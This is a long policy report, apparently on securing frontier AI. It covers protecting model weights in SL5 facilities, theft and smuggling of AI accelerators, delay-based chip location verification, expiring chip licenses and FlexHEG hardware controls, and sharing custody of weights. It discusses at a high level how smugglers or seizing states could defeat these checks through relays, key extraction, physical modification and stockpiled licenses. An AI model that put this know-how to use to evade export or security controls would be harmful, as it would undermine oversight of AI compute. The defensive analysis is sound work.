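The RAND experts who disagreed about SL5 were judging a facility that nobody had built, and their views have yet to be tested. Nevo suggests a pilot center that only runs models, and quarterly attacks on important AI systems by teams from the National Security Agency, the CIA and the US military's Cyber Command. If those teams repeatedly stole the weights from a pilot center, that would be a good reason not to build the full-scale version.

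Nevo puts the cost of full-scale facilities in the tens of billions of dollars. That is a lot for a security program but small compared with the hundreds of billions that IAPS says American data center operators plan to invest each year. Companies are still unlikely to pay for the facilities alone, because some of the harm from a theft would fall on the public, and a developer that slowed down for security would fall behind rivals that didn't. Nevo therefore proposes that the government own the facilities and run them in partnership with industry. Developers might well lose more money from slower research than from building the facilities.

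### Whether a few months of protection are worth the price

Another objection to SL5 is that the models it protects soon lose their value to a thief. If open-weight models trail the best closed models by about four months, someone who steals a new model has only that long before anyone can download one as good. The exemption in the EU code rests on similar reasoning.

Weights are easier to protect if they stay useful for only a short time. A developer would have to cap outbound traffic at about 8 kilobytes per second for the theft of a 2-terabyte file, compressed eightfold, to take a year. If a four-month delay were enough, the cap could rise to about 24 kilobytes per second. The developer needs continuous protection because each new model replaces the last, but it can use the same building for all of them.

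The four-month figure may also understate what a thief gains, because such comparisons start when a company releases its model. The SL5 draft mainly covers models in internal use, which may be released much later or not at all. If a developer used a model internally for six months before releasing it, and open-weight models caught up four months after the release, a thief who stole it on the first day of internal use would be ten months ahead of the public.

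How much a few months matter depends on how fast the field is moving. RAND's study of research insights cites a rate at which the computing power needed for a given result halves every eight months. At that rate, four months of progress saves about 30 percent, which is useful to a rival but hardly decisive. If automated research made progress five times faster, four months would bring as much progress as 20 months at the old rate and cut the computing power needed by more than 80 percent. People who expect such acceleration have good reason to pay for SL5. Those who expect steady progress have a much weaker case for going beyond SL3, unless they worry about a specific danger, such as a new ability to attack computer networks, where a few months would give defenders time to fix their systems.

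The gap could change. It depends partly on companies continuing to publish strong models, which they could stop doing for commercial or legal reasons. If the House Homeland Security Committee is right about how Chinese developers have kept up, it also depends on distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Rivals could use distillation to narrow a developer's lead even if the weights were secure. If developers found a way to limit distillation, the gap would probably grow and the weights would be more worth stealing.

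Thiergart and colleagues want SL5 to stop attackers from altering models or shutting them down, as well as from copying them. The existence of an equally capable open-weight model does not protect a government or power company from a hidden change in the model it already uses.

The short gap is a problem for the task force's plan to prepare SL5 now and activate it only when needed. The draft allows six months for activation, while the task force's web page gives three to six. A developer that waited until it had a dangerous model could finish activation two months after open-weight models had caught up, and its model would have had weaker protection in the meantime. To avoid this, the developer would have to decide to activate SL5 before training the model, when it can't be sure what the model will be able to do. Nevo's pilot centers could also house models in an emergency if they turn out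 to be more dangerous than expected, but only if someone builds the centers beforehand.

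## Stolen and smuggled chips, and checking where a chip is

Most rules in these security standards apply inside a data center, but accelerators often go missing before they reach one. Thieves steal them from trucks and warehouses. Smugglers buy them through a company that hides the real customer, then ship them to a country where American export controls restrict their sale, usually China. The owner of stolen chips eventually notices and calls the police, but neither the seller nor the customer in a smuggling scheme has a reason to report it, since the seller has been paid and the customer has the chips.

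### Robbery on the road

In 2026, robbers in California twice disabled the private security car escorting a truckload of data center hardware, and each time the truck drove on and disappeared. Tom's Hardware's *Cargo thieves ram security escorts to hijack AI hardware shipments in California*, which summarizes a WIRED investigation, reports that one attacker hit the escort from behind and fled, and another spun the escort off the road with a maneuver police use to end car chases. Investigators believe the truck drivers took part. Both thefts involved trucking companies' registration numbers that had recently changed hands, which lets criminals book freight in the name of an established company.

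The evidence for these two attacks is thin. The accounts come from Gerardo Pachuca, a former Los Angeles sheriff's detective who now consults on cargo crime. According to TechSpot, WIRED asked five law enforcement agencies but could not confirm the attacks, because Pachuca gave too few details to identify the cases. Two other freight security specialists backed him up. NBC News later described two similar attacks, summarized in IBTimes UK's *Organised Thieves Steal Over $100M in AI Data Centre Equipment*. One truck was carrying $13 million of server equipment to Georgia, and the other $10 million of rack components to Texas. These may be the same robberies, since Pachuca spoke to both NBC and WIRED, but WIRED gave Southern California as the destination.

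Police have confirmed a less dramatic theft in Chino, California, on February 20, 2026. Two vehicles boxed in a truck at an intersection, and thieves cut the trailer's lock and took computer equipment. Officers arrested two suspects, according to CDLLife's *Video shows thieves boxing in commercial truck at intersection*. Another shipment may have been stolen without force. On August 29, a truck with a food company's logo collected six pallets of Nvidia hardware in Oakland and never delivered them to Fort Worth, Texas. RedState's *$11.4 Million in Nvidia Hardware Is Missing* (2026) reports that the buyers noticed the hardware was missing in early September and that the victim went to the police on September 13. Police have not confirmed the $11.4 million value or said what kind of hardware it was.

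Cargo thieves are now going after more valuable loads. The data firm Verisk CargoNet counted 677 cargo thefts of all kinds in the United States and Canada in the second quarter of 2026, 26 percent fewer than a year earlier, but estimated losses rose from $135.7 million to $304.6 million. AI hardware is unusually attractive to thieves because export controls have pushed its price in China above the American price, while stolen goods normally sell at a steep discount. Nvidia's DGX B300 server costs roughly $550,000 in the United States and more than $1.1 million in China, according to Tom's Hardware. Investigators say signals from stolen components suggest that many end up overseas, though nobody has publicly traced where individual loads went.

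Robbery is still a slow way to equip a large data center. If the $13 million load had been entirely DGX B300 servers, it would have held about 24 of them, or roughly 190 chips at eight accelerators per server. A buyer who wanted 10,000 chips would need more than 50 such loads.

### Smuggling through shell buyers

Erich Grunewald, a researcher at IAPS, estimated in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* that smuggled shipments range from a handful of accelerators to 10,000. He said that a distributor or shell company usually imports the chips legally into a third country such as Malaysia, relabels them, sends them on to China and disappears.

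Alan Hao Hsu and his Texas company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty to smuggling in October 2025. According to the US Department of Justice, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 accelerators between October 2024 and May 2025, and falsified paperwork to hide what the goods were and where they were going.

In other cases, prosecutors had announced charges but not yet proved them. In November 2025 the department accused a group of sending chips to China through Thailand and Malaysia. It alleged that the group had shipped 400 of the older A100 accelerators, and that the authorities had stopped two more shipments, one of ten supercomputers containing H100s and one of 50 H200s.

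The largest case concerns servers made by Super Micro, an American company. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people, including the company's co-founder Wally Liaw. Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026) summarizes the indictment. Prosecutors allege that an intermediary in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, and that servers were shipped from the United States through Taiwan and Southeast Asia, then on to China in unmarked boxes. About $510 million worth allegedly went to China this way between late April and mid-May 2025. The $2.5 billion is what the intermediary allegedly bought, not the amount proved or specifically alleged to have reached China. Prosecutors also allege that the group set up replica servers to deceive inspectors.

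If the allegation is correct, smugglers moved hardware in those few weeks worth about five times as much as all the data center equipment stolen on the road between June and October 2026, which NBC put at just over $100 million.

Nobody knows how many chips have been smuggled. *The Chip Security Act*, a defense of the bill of that name by the advocacy group Center for AI Safety Action Fund, cites an estimate that 140,000 chips worth $5 billion to $7 billion were smuggled to China in 2024. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that the nonprofit C4ADS examined trade between 2022 and 2025 and identified only $13.4 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips moving along regional smuggling routes. The two figures are compatible because investigators can document only the transactions that leave records, but the difference shows how much of the larger estimate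 depends on inference.

C4ADS also linked $4.6 billion of hardware purchases to Megaspeed, a Singapore company that American and Singaporean authorities are investigating over suspected diversion. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that Nvidia counted every chip of its own there. In 2025 Huang said there was no evidence of any AI chip diversion, a claim that Hsu's guilty plea has since made untenable. In October 2026 Nvidia instead called the diversion "a drop in the ocean" compared with the computing power China already has, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026).

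### Measuring distance by delay

An export license names the place where a chip is supposed to go. Location verification checks whether it is there. A satellite receiver is poorly suited to this, because GPS signals are too weak to get through the walls of a data center and are easy to fake. In the theft of the load bound for Texas, the tracking app apparently showed false coordinates while the truck drove off. Delay-based verification instead relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light:

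1. The chip maker builds a private key into each chip and keeps a record of the matching public key.
2. A landmark server, which is a trusted computer at a known place, sends the chip a new random number and notes the time.
3. The chip signs the number with its private key and sends the signature back.
4. The server notes when the answer arrives and uses the public key to check that it came from the right chip.
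5. The server converts the delay into a maximum distance.

The calculation in the last step is

distance ≤ signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

The time is halved because the signal travels both ways. Light covers about 300,000 kilometers per second, so an answer after 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 km away. Light in optical fiber travels about a third more slowly, which brings the limit down to about 1,000 km. The larger figure is safer because a smuggler could send the signal by radio, which travels through air at almost the speed of light.

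Real delays are longer than the distance alone would require because cables take detours, network equipment holds data up, and the chip needs time to sign. Each extra millisecond of round-trip delay adds 150 km to the chip's maximum possible distance, calculated at the speed of light. The server can remove most of the random delays by sending many challenges and using the fastest answer. With several landmark servers, each server's maximum distance defines a circle around it, and the chip must be where the circles overlap.

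How useful this is depends on geography. Kuala Lumpur is about 1,900 km from Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, so an answer to a server in Kuala Lumpur within 12 milliseconds rules out China. Hanoi is less than 150 km from the Chinese border, so ruling out China there requires an answer in under a millisecond. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund claims an accuracy of about 50 miles, or 80 km. At light speed, this requires a total delay of about half a millisecond, including the time for signing. That seems optimistic unless a landmark server is close to each data center. TechSpot reports that Tim Fist, a former engineer, expects the method to identify the country, which is more realistic and enough for most export licenses.

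### What the answer proves

A relay cannot make a chip seem closer than it is. Suppose smugglers take a chip from Kuala Lumpur to Shenzhen and leave a computer behind to respond in its place. The computer lacks the chip's private key, so it has to forward each challenge to Shenzhen and wait for the signature. The two cities are about 2,500 km apart, so the round trip adds at least 17 milliseconds to the response. The smugglers can't collect signatures in advance, because each challenge contains a new random number.

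This reasoning fails if the smugglers can copy the key out of the chip. The computer in Kuala Lumpur could then sign every challenge immediately while the chip worked in China. Smugglers have as long as they need to take the chip apart, and researchers have already used the TEE.fail attack to extract a similar key from Intel's system. If each chip has its own key and must be opened to extract it, smugglers would have to repeat the work thousands of times. A software flaw that exposed the keys would be much more serious, because smugglers could use it on every chip they held with little extra work.

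The landmark servers must also be trustworthy, since an intruder who controlled one could report false times. Each check shows only where the chip was at that moment, so a chip checked once a month could be shipped elsewhere the day after a check.

A chip that does not answer a location check may be in China, but it may also be broken, switched off, in a warehouse or behind a strict firewall. Accelerators on the isolated network in the SL5 draft couldn't answer an outside server at all. If a million exported chips should answer and 2 percent are silent on a given day for innocent reasons, investigators would have 20,000 chips to follow up, and 5,000 smuggled ones could easily go unnoticed among them. However, smugglers often take whole shipments, so a buyer whose entire order goes silent would stand out, and that would be a good reason to send an inspector.

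Location verification also doesn't detect seizure in place. If a government takes over a data center and leaves the machines where they are, every chip will still pass the location check.

### Tests and Nvidia's own tool

Transformer reports a successful demonstration of the method on Nvidia's H100 chip, with ordinary servers rented from Google's cloud as landmarks. Two people told Reuters that Google already tracks the location of its own AI chips for security. But Google controls the buildings where those chips run, so its experience is little evidence of how well tracking would work against customers who want to deceive the system.

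Checking where chips are would cost little compared with their value. IAPS estimates that worldwide coverage would take 100 to 500 landmark servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. It thinks the necessary firmware update might cost less than $1 million and the rollout could take as little as six months.

Nvidia revealed its own tool, Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025 and released it generally in May 2026. Customers install an open-source program on their servers that sends data such as temperature, power use and faults to Nvidia's cloud service. The time the servers take to communicate with Nvidia's can indicate which country a chip is in. According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), the program runs on three generations of chips but provides cryptographic attestation only for the two newest, Blackwell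 and Vera Rubin. A dishonest customer could therefore probably feed the tool false data more easily for the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100.

The tool was voluntary at launch, and Jacobs pointed out in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that smugglers could decline to install it. By early November 2026, Nvidia required new cloud partners in Southeast Asia to take part. On November 30, it extended the requirement to all neoclouds (companies that specialize in renting out accelerators) outside the United States. They must let Nvidia verify the identity and location of their chips when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department's export control office, carries out an audit. Nvidia also plans to inspect customers' sites after delivery.

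TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the tool covers more than 100,000 accelerators. That is fewer than the estimated number smuggled in 2024 alone. Nvidia has not announced a timetable or penalties for customers who refuse. The rule also does not cover a shell company that never meant to rent out its chips.

### What the Chip Security Act would require

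The Chip Security Act would turn such checks into a legal duty. Senator Tom Cotton and a group of House members from both parties introduced it in May 2025. News reports have described the bill in contradictory ways. Asianet Newsable, relaying a statement from the House committee on China, wrote in March 2026 that it mandates location verification. ZDNet Korea, relaying Bloomberg, wrote that it forces companies to adopt neither location tracking nor remote shutdown. The wording of the main requirement has in fact become weaker over time:

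| Version | What the mechanism on an exported chip must do | Deadline after enactment |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025, as introduced | "implement location verification" | 180 days |
| August 2025, proposed amendment to the defense bill | "permits location verification" | One year |
| March 2026, House committee | "enables reliable verification of whether the product has been illegally diverted" | One year |

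The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) shows the change from the introduced wording. It also added a list of acceptable mechanisms, including periodic inspections or inventories at the customer's site, certification by an American company that keeps control of the chips, and signals to a landmark server. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the March 2026 text and notes that one of these is enough and that the Commerce Department chooses which. ZDNet Korea's reading is therefore closer to the text. Companies would have to be able to show whether a chip has ended up where it should not be, but the department could accept an inspection instead of a signal. The Congressional Budget Office read the bill the same way in its cost estimate, *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), which lists audits, legal attestations and location trackers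 as possible mechanisms.

The 2025 drafts would also require license holders to report credible information that a chip is in the wrong place, has a different user, or shows signs of tampering. ZDNet Korea reports that the March 2026 version allows the department to waive some rules if they would harm American competitiveness. The Congressional Budget Office expects the bill to require the equivalent of ten full-time employees, at a cost of $12 million through 2031. With so few people, the department would have to rely mostly on companies to check themselves.

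The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 0 on March 26, 2026, a week after the Super Micro charges. By November it was in the Senate's version of the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for decades. Scrutiny of Nvidia's ties to Megaspeed then gave it new momentum. Huang resigned on November 12 and returned 11 days later. On December 3 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, became the last leader to approve including the bill in the final defense package, people familiar with the talks told Bloomberg reporter Eastland. Eastland describes the requirement as "location tracking or inventory monitoring", so it still seems to allow either method. As of December 4 Congress had not yet passed the package, and the White House could still press for changes.

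### Objections and replies

Chip makers doubt that the tracking would work. The Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill who has designed chips, says Nvidia's representatives told him in private that of course they could do it. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) notes that the representatives never put this in writing and that Nvidia has not confirmed it. But Nvidia now requires foreign neoclouds to use a tool that reports location, so "infeasible" is hard to defend. "Untested" is a fairer complaint, because the demonstration on H100s shows that the method can work but not how well it would withstand smugglers with a workshop and a few thousand chips to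 practice on. The associations want the system validated at global scale before any mandate, and supporters reply that this can't be done without deploying it.

Another objection is that the law would put back doors or kill switches into chips. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund replies that the act "explicitly forbids these mechanisms", but this overstates the clause it quotes, which says only that nothing in the act should be read as *requiring* a mechanism that hinders a chip's function. Companies would still be free to add one. A location check doesn't need such a mechanism, though, because the chip only has to respond to a query.

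The group's assurance about privacy has a similar weakness. The group says location data would stay with companies unless they had a problem to report. But *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (Huizenga, 2025) would let the Commerce Department keep a record of the location and current user of every covered chip and make license holders supply the information. That may be sensible for enforcing export controls, but a foreign customer has reason to see it as government surveillance.

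The commercial objection stems from this distrust. Chinese authorities have already questioned Nvidia about the security of its chips, and other governments might turn to suppliers such as Huawei rather than buy hardware that sends information to an American company. Supporters of tracking answer that without it, the United States would have to restrict sales to any country where smugglers operate, which would drive customers away faster. They are probably right in the short term, because Huawei remains far behind in quality and scale, but the objection will become stronger as Chinese chips improve.

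Rehman argues instead that the bill's "periodic" inspections are too weak, because a company that knows the date can move incriminating hardware beforehand. An inspector who only counts servers may also count fakes, like the replicas alleged in the Super Micro case. Digital signatures would help, because a dummy server cannot sign a challenge. An inspector could arrive unannounced with a portable landmark server and challenge every chip in the building, even at a site with no outside connection. Such visits would cost more than remote signals. According to Infobae, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, found in September 2026 that remote signals were the cheapest option.

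### Chips that never move

A Chinese company can also use a restricted chip without importing it, by renting time on a machine in Malaysia. That chip would pass every location check. Kasanmascheff explains in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* that, under a Commerce Department rule in force since November 19, 2026, exporters need a license to send some chips to foreign data centers that provide a large amount of computing power to firms based in China and certain other countries. An operator may also need a license if it starts using chips it already has to provide that much computing power to such firms. The AI Overwatch Act, which leaders have approved for the same defense package, would further restrict remote access and block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months.

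Finding out who really rents or owns a chip requires information from people rather than signals. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which the Senate has passed, would pay whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the fines resulting from their reports. Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* reports that the bill would also protect them from retaliation. A $100 million fine would earn a whistleblower at least $10 million, which could persuade a shell company employee who knows where the chips went to come forward.

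If investigators find a diverted chip in China, they have no practical way to get it back, and it will keep working. Foster plans to propose a stricter law in 2027 that would require advanced chips to confirm they have a valid license before operating.

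## Chips that stop working without authorization

Since at least May 2025, Representative Foster has wanted chips that won't start without a proper export license, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*. This would also matter if a government seized a data center, because even if encryption kept the weights from that government, the government would still have thousands of working accelerators.

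People use "kill switch" for two mechanisms. A remote off switch stops a chip when the chip receives a command. An expiring license stops the chip unless it keeps receiving permission to run. Cutting the network connection therefore defeats the off switch, but a licensed chip still stops when its license runs out.

A remote off switch is nearly useless against a state that seizes a data center, because the state then controls the network connection and can block the stop signal. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, makes the same point about stolen chips, since nobody can reliably send a stop signal to a shielded chip in an unknown place with no internet connection. An off switch can still work against a customer who has to stay online.

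### How an expiring license works

Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*, worked out a simple version, called offline licensing because the chip needs no network connection. A license is a small file that names one chip and gives it an allowance of clock cycles, the steps in which a processor works. It is used as follows:

1. A regulator approves the chip's owner and signs a license with a private key. The owner can load it over a network or carry it in on a drive.
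2. When the chip starts, or uses up its allowance, it looks for a new license. It checks the signature, its own identity number and the license number, which must be higher than that of any license it has used before.
3. The chip records the license number in memory that is hard to alter, so that the owner can't use the same license twice.
4. The chip counts down the allowance as it works. At zero it halts and looks for another license.

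Petrie's example license allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which would last a chip running at 1.5 billion cycles per second just under eight days. Counting cycles is simple, but an owner can save them up by leaving the chip idle. A clock that measures real time prevents this, but it needs its own power supply and protection against tampering. Owners could also stockpile unused licenses, so before issuing more, the regulator might ask for a signed report from the chip showing that it has used the old ones.

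When a chip's license ends, the chip can slow down instead of stopping completely. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) allows for reduced capacity as well as shutdown, and *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) argues for slowing chips because a full shutdown also disrupts unrelated work on the same system. Slowing chips disrupts legitimate customers less, but it also protects less against seizure. A state that seized 100,000 accelerators running at a tenth of their speed would have roughly the computing power of 10,000 at full speed.

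### How long a license should last

A state that seizes chips with a 30-day license can use them fully for up to 30 days. A one-day license reduces that to one day, but a day-long outage at the licensing service would then shut down every customer's chips.

For illustration, the table assumes that owners replace each license when half of it is left, and that each of 100,000 accelerators does 400 trillion useful operations per second.

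| License | Longest full use after renewals stop | Operations in that time | Outage the chips will always survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 90 days | 3 × 10²⁶ | 45 days |
| 30 days | 30 days | 10²⁶ | 15 days |
| 7 days | 7 days | 2.4 × 10²⁵ | 3.5 days |
| 1 day | 1 day | 3.5 × 10²⁴ | 12 hours |

With a 30-day license, the seizing state could do about as much computing as the training threshold in California's SB 53, which might be enough to train a substantial model of its own. A one-week license looks like a better compromise for a site at serious risk of seizure, provided renewals can be delivered another way. Petrie suggests satellite links or couriers carrying storage devices, with licenses that last for days to allow time to arrange this.

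The issuer can't shorten a license it has already granted. If relations with a host state deteriorate, the issuer can switch to one-day licenses, but a chip with a new 90-day license can keep working for three months. The issuer therefore has to act on early warnings, and customers may take shorter licenses as a sign that it is about to cut them off.

The chip may also limit how short a license can be. Petrie's firmware version might have only tens or hundreds of spare bits for permanently recording used licenses. If each license used one bit, a chip with 100 bits and a working life of five years could accept a new license only every 18 days on average. The chip can avoid this limit by generating a random number and accepting only a license made for that number, but it then has to request a license every time it starts.

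### Locks in firmware and locks in silicon

The fastest way to introduce licenses is through firmware, the basic software built into a device. Petrie estimated in 2024 that a robust version would take about six months to develop and that within a year it could reach both new chips and those already sold. Public documentation suggests that Nvidia's H100 has the necessary features. It accepts only firmware that Nvidia has signed, and it can block older versions.

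Nvidia tried something similar in 2021, when it limited how fast some of its consumer graphics cards could mine cryptocurrency. Within weeks, it accidentally released a development driver that removed the limit on one model. A mistake like this would be harder to correct on seized chips, because the new owner would refuse to install the fix. An attacker who has the chip can also disturb its voltage while it checks a signature, which sometimes makes it accept altered firmware.

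Petrie's 2025 design puts the lock in the chip's circuits instead. It spreads thousands of small "security blocks" across the chip, each controlling an essential operation, such as part of the route that data takes. Each block generates its own random number, checks the license made for it and stops its part of the chip when the license's allowance runs out. A block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use roughly 0.5 percent of an H100's transistors. The blocks hold only a public key, which can check licenses but not create them, so an attacker who read the key out of the chip could not use it to forge licenses.

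Having so many blocks makes physical attack much harder. Someone who could bypass each block without damage 99.9 percent of the time would bypass all 10,000 on only about one chip in 22,000. Real attackers may do better, because they could perhaps tolerate a few failures, as chip makers do when they sell accelerators with faulty sections switched off. They might also exploit a design flaw shared by all the blocks to bypass them together. Petrie suggests mixing several designs, including some that use no cryptography.

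These blocks lose their allowance when the power goes off, so an owner could disable the chips at once by cutting the power as soldiers arrived, even if the licenses had time left. But every chip would also need a new license after an ordinary power failure, which would be a nuisance in a country with an unreliable grid.

### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

A license of this kind can only switch a chip on or off. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposed a system called FlexHEG that could also enforce rules about what the chip does. ARIA, a British government agency that funds research, commissioned the work.

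Each accelerator would share a sealed enclosure with a second, smaller chip called a guarantee processor, which would monitor the data and instructions going in and out. The processor could sign statements about the accelerator's work without revealing the details, for example that training a model took less than a certain amount of computation. It could also enforce rules, such as blocking large training runs without a license or letting weights leave only in encrypted form. It could be set to work only if a location check showed that the chip was near a trusted server.

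In the strongest version, the guarantee processor sits on the only path into the accelerator, so it can control what goes in even if nobody trusts the accelerator's maker. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) calls this an interlock. It estimates that encrypting everything an H100 exchanges with its neighbors over its fastest links would take computing work equal to about 3 percent of the chip's capacity, and it proposes dedicated circuits for that work.

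The enclosure would erase its secret keys when its sensors detected an intrusion, as the modules that hold banks' payment keys do. It could also destroy the accelerator electrically. Petrie and colleagues keep this self-destruct system separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely.

Accelerators are hard to seal because they need cooling, and one can give off 1,200 watts of heat. An enclosure around a whole rack is easier to design, but repairs are still a problem. If 5 percent of accelerators failed each year, a sealed rack of 72 would have three or four failures annually. Someone would have to open the enclosure to replace them, or the operator would have to include spares and leave the failed chips inside.

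The rules come in signed updates. A guarantee processor might accept an update only if, say, five of seven governments had signed it, and important changes could require more signatures than small ones. The processor would block the accelerator if its owner missed a regular update, which might be due every three months. Without this deadline, an owner could avoid a new rule by never installing the update.

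The signatories could promise never to reduce a chip below some minimum level of service. Petrie and Aarne point out that a generous minimum would leave little power to enforce anything, while a very low one would reassure nobody. If the permanent part of the software had a security flaw, its makers would need the owner's cooperation to fix it.

Some rules are also impossible to write. A guarantee processor can count operations, but it can't detect whether someone searching a program for security flaws intends to fix or exploit them.

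### What exists in late 2026

No accelerator on the market is known to have an expiring license of this kind or a complete FlexHEG system. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a review published in April 2026, calls enforcement built into hardware "largely theoretical". Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence is in use, but CBS News describes it as a way to verify chips and does not mention disabling them.

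Some of the parts exist. Petrie and Aarne mention a FlexHEG prototype that measures a chip's power use, which can help identify what kind of work the chip is doing. *Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs*, presented at the BSides Las Vegas security conference in August 2025, describes tests of a mechanism that would physically destroy a chip in response to tampering. Four of the eight tests destroyed the chip, and at least one left it intact. The researchers had not yet connected the mechanism to tamper sensors, and such a device would need safety approval before anyone could ship it or install it in a data center.

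Petrie and Aarne wanted FlexHEG ready for large-scale use by 2027. That now looks unachievable for versions built into the accelerator. They estimate that adding FlexHEG to all leading chip designs would take one to four years, and that older chips would remain useful for frontier work for about three to four years after that. If chip makers began in January 2027, protected chips would replace unprotected ones at the frontier between about 2030 and 2034. Firmware and add-on parts would be quicker but less secure.

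### Nvidia's objections

Nvidia rejected such controls entirely in an August 2025 blog post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, writing that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". It called the controls a gift to hackers and a single point of failure, and compared them to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake. Nvidia's processors are used in medical scanners and air-traffic radar systems, where a mistaken shutdown could endanger lives.

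The post is less convincing on secrecy. Much of it criticizes controls that work without the user's knowledge or consent, whereas Petrie and colleagues want a published design that buyers can inspect. A rule could also exempt the scanners by covering only data center accelerators. But a buyer who accepts a license at purchase has not agreed to every later refusal to renew it, so Nvidia's comparison with the parking brake still partly applies.

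Nvidia also cites the Clipper chip, a 1993 American encryption chip that let the government recover users' keys. Researchers found serious flaws in it, and users distrusted it. The precedent is only partly relevant, because a key for signing licenses doesn't let anyone read a customer's data. But it does show that such systems are hard to design, and it suggests that foreign buyers are likely to distrust them.

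The risk that many chips will fail at once is harder to address. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, including some at hospitals and airlines, though nobody had attacked them. A licensing service could do similar damage by issuing defective licenses or failing to issue any. Longer licenses and staggered renewal dates would reduce the danger, but longer licenses would also give a state that seized the chips more time to use them.

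### Who holds the signing key

An attacker who steals the signing key can create unlimited licenses, so smuggled and seized chips would run forever. Destroying every copy of the key would eventually shut down all the lawful chips. With FlexHEG, someone who can sign updates could also write a rule that disables a rival's chips.

Supporters of licensing reply that no single organization should hold that power. Several regulators could each keep a key, and a chip would accept a license only if enough of them had signed it. Threshold sharing, which splits one key among several holders, has much the same effect. If each of five regulators had a 5 percent chance of having its key stolen, the chance of at least three thefts would be about 0.1 percent. This assumes the thefts are independent, which is unrealistic if all five regulators use the same equipment. Petrie also recommends tamper-resistant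 storage, backups in different places, and separate keys for different batches of chips.

Sharing the key also makes a legitimate shutdown harder. If any three of five signatures are enough to keep the chips running, three holders must refuse before the chips stop. Two governments that wanted to disable a seized data center would fail if the other three kept signing, perhaps because one of them had seized it and the others were its allies. If all five had to sign, any one government could stop the chips, including in a trade dispute. Petrie and colleagues favor requiring several major states to approve each rule, which would protect buyers against one government's whims but be slow in a crisis.

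### China and the H20

In the summer of 2025, China's Cyberspace Administration summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chip contained a back door, PC Gamer reports. Nvidia had designed the H20 for China to comply with American export rules, and the United States had just lifted restrictions on it. The regulator claimed that American experts had revealed tracking and remote shutdown features in Nvidia's chips. Nvidia denied this and published its blog post within days.

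The timing gave Nvidia a commercial reason to reject kill switches as firmly as possible, but that doesn't make its technical arguments wrong. The regulator was suspicious of location checks as well as remote shutdown. It asked whether location features could give the United States access to secure systems, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*.

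By December 2026 Nvidia was telling investors to expect no revenue from China, Eastland reports. American export controls and China's support for its own chip makers also reduce sales, so the loss shouldn't be blamed mainly on fear of kill switches. But the episode shows that a foreign government may distrust a chip even when its maker denies that it has a kill switch. Announcing a kill switch would probably make it even harder to sell chips to China.

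Buyers elsewhere might accept a license if they could not get the chips otherwise. Petrie argues that Washington could allow sales it now forbids if it could stop the chips later. Buyers could also have independent experts compare random samples of the chips with the published design. Petrie and colleagues offer a milder option, a FlexHEG system that only verifies how owners use their chips and cannot stop the chips from working. That might ease buyers' fears, but it would not help after a seizure.

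### What disabling cannot do

Chips sold without a license requirement will keep working without authorization unless their owners install firmware that adds one. Governments can press lawful owners to do so, for instance by making it a condition of future purchases, but a smuggler or a state that seized the chips would keep the old firmware. A country that makes its own accelerators can leave the requirement out.

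A successful physical modification removes the protection. Petrie and Aarne think states can probably defeat the best enclosures available today, though they can't estimate the cost per chip. That cost matters because a data center holds so many chips. If each chip took two hours to modify, modifying 100,000 at 50 workbenches running day and night would take more than five months. A state might accept that delay, or modify only the few hundred chips it needs to run a stolen model.

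Cutting the power is simpler when the chips are in a cooperative country. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that outsiders could confirm the shutdown from the site's power draw, perhaps with thermal imaging. But a state that seizes the building may also control its power.

Disabling chips does not protect weights that someone has already copied, because the thief can run them on other accelerators. Weights stored on the disabled machines also remain on their drives, where only encryption can protect them.

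## Splitting control of weights among several custodians

Whoever holds the decryption key decides what happens to encrypted weights. If only the developer has the key, a government needs to put pressure on just one company to get it, and customers lose the model if that company disappears. A developer can instead share control with custodians, which are people or bodies that hold weights or keys on agreed terms. There are three main arrangements:

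- An escrow agent keeps a complete backup copy of the weights and hands it over only on agreed conditions. This protects against loss, but the agent could run or leak the model without anyone's help.
- One party stores the encrypted weights and another holds the key. Neither can run the model alone, but once the key holder has released the key, it has no further say.
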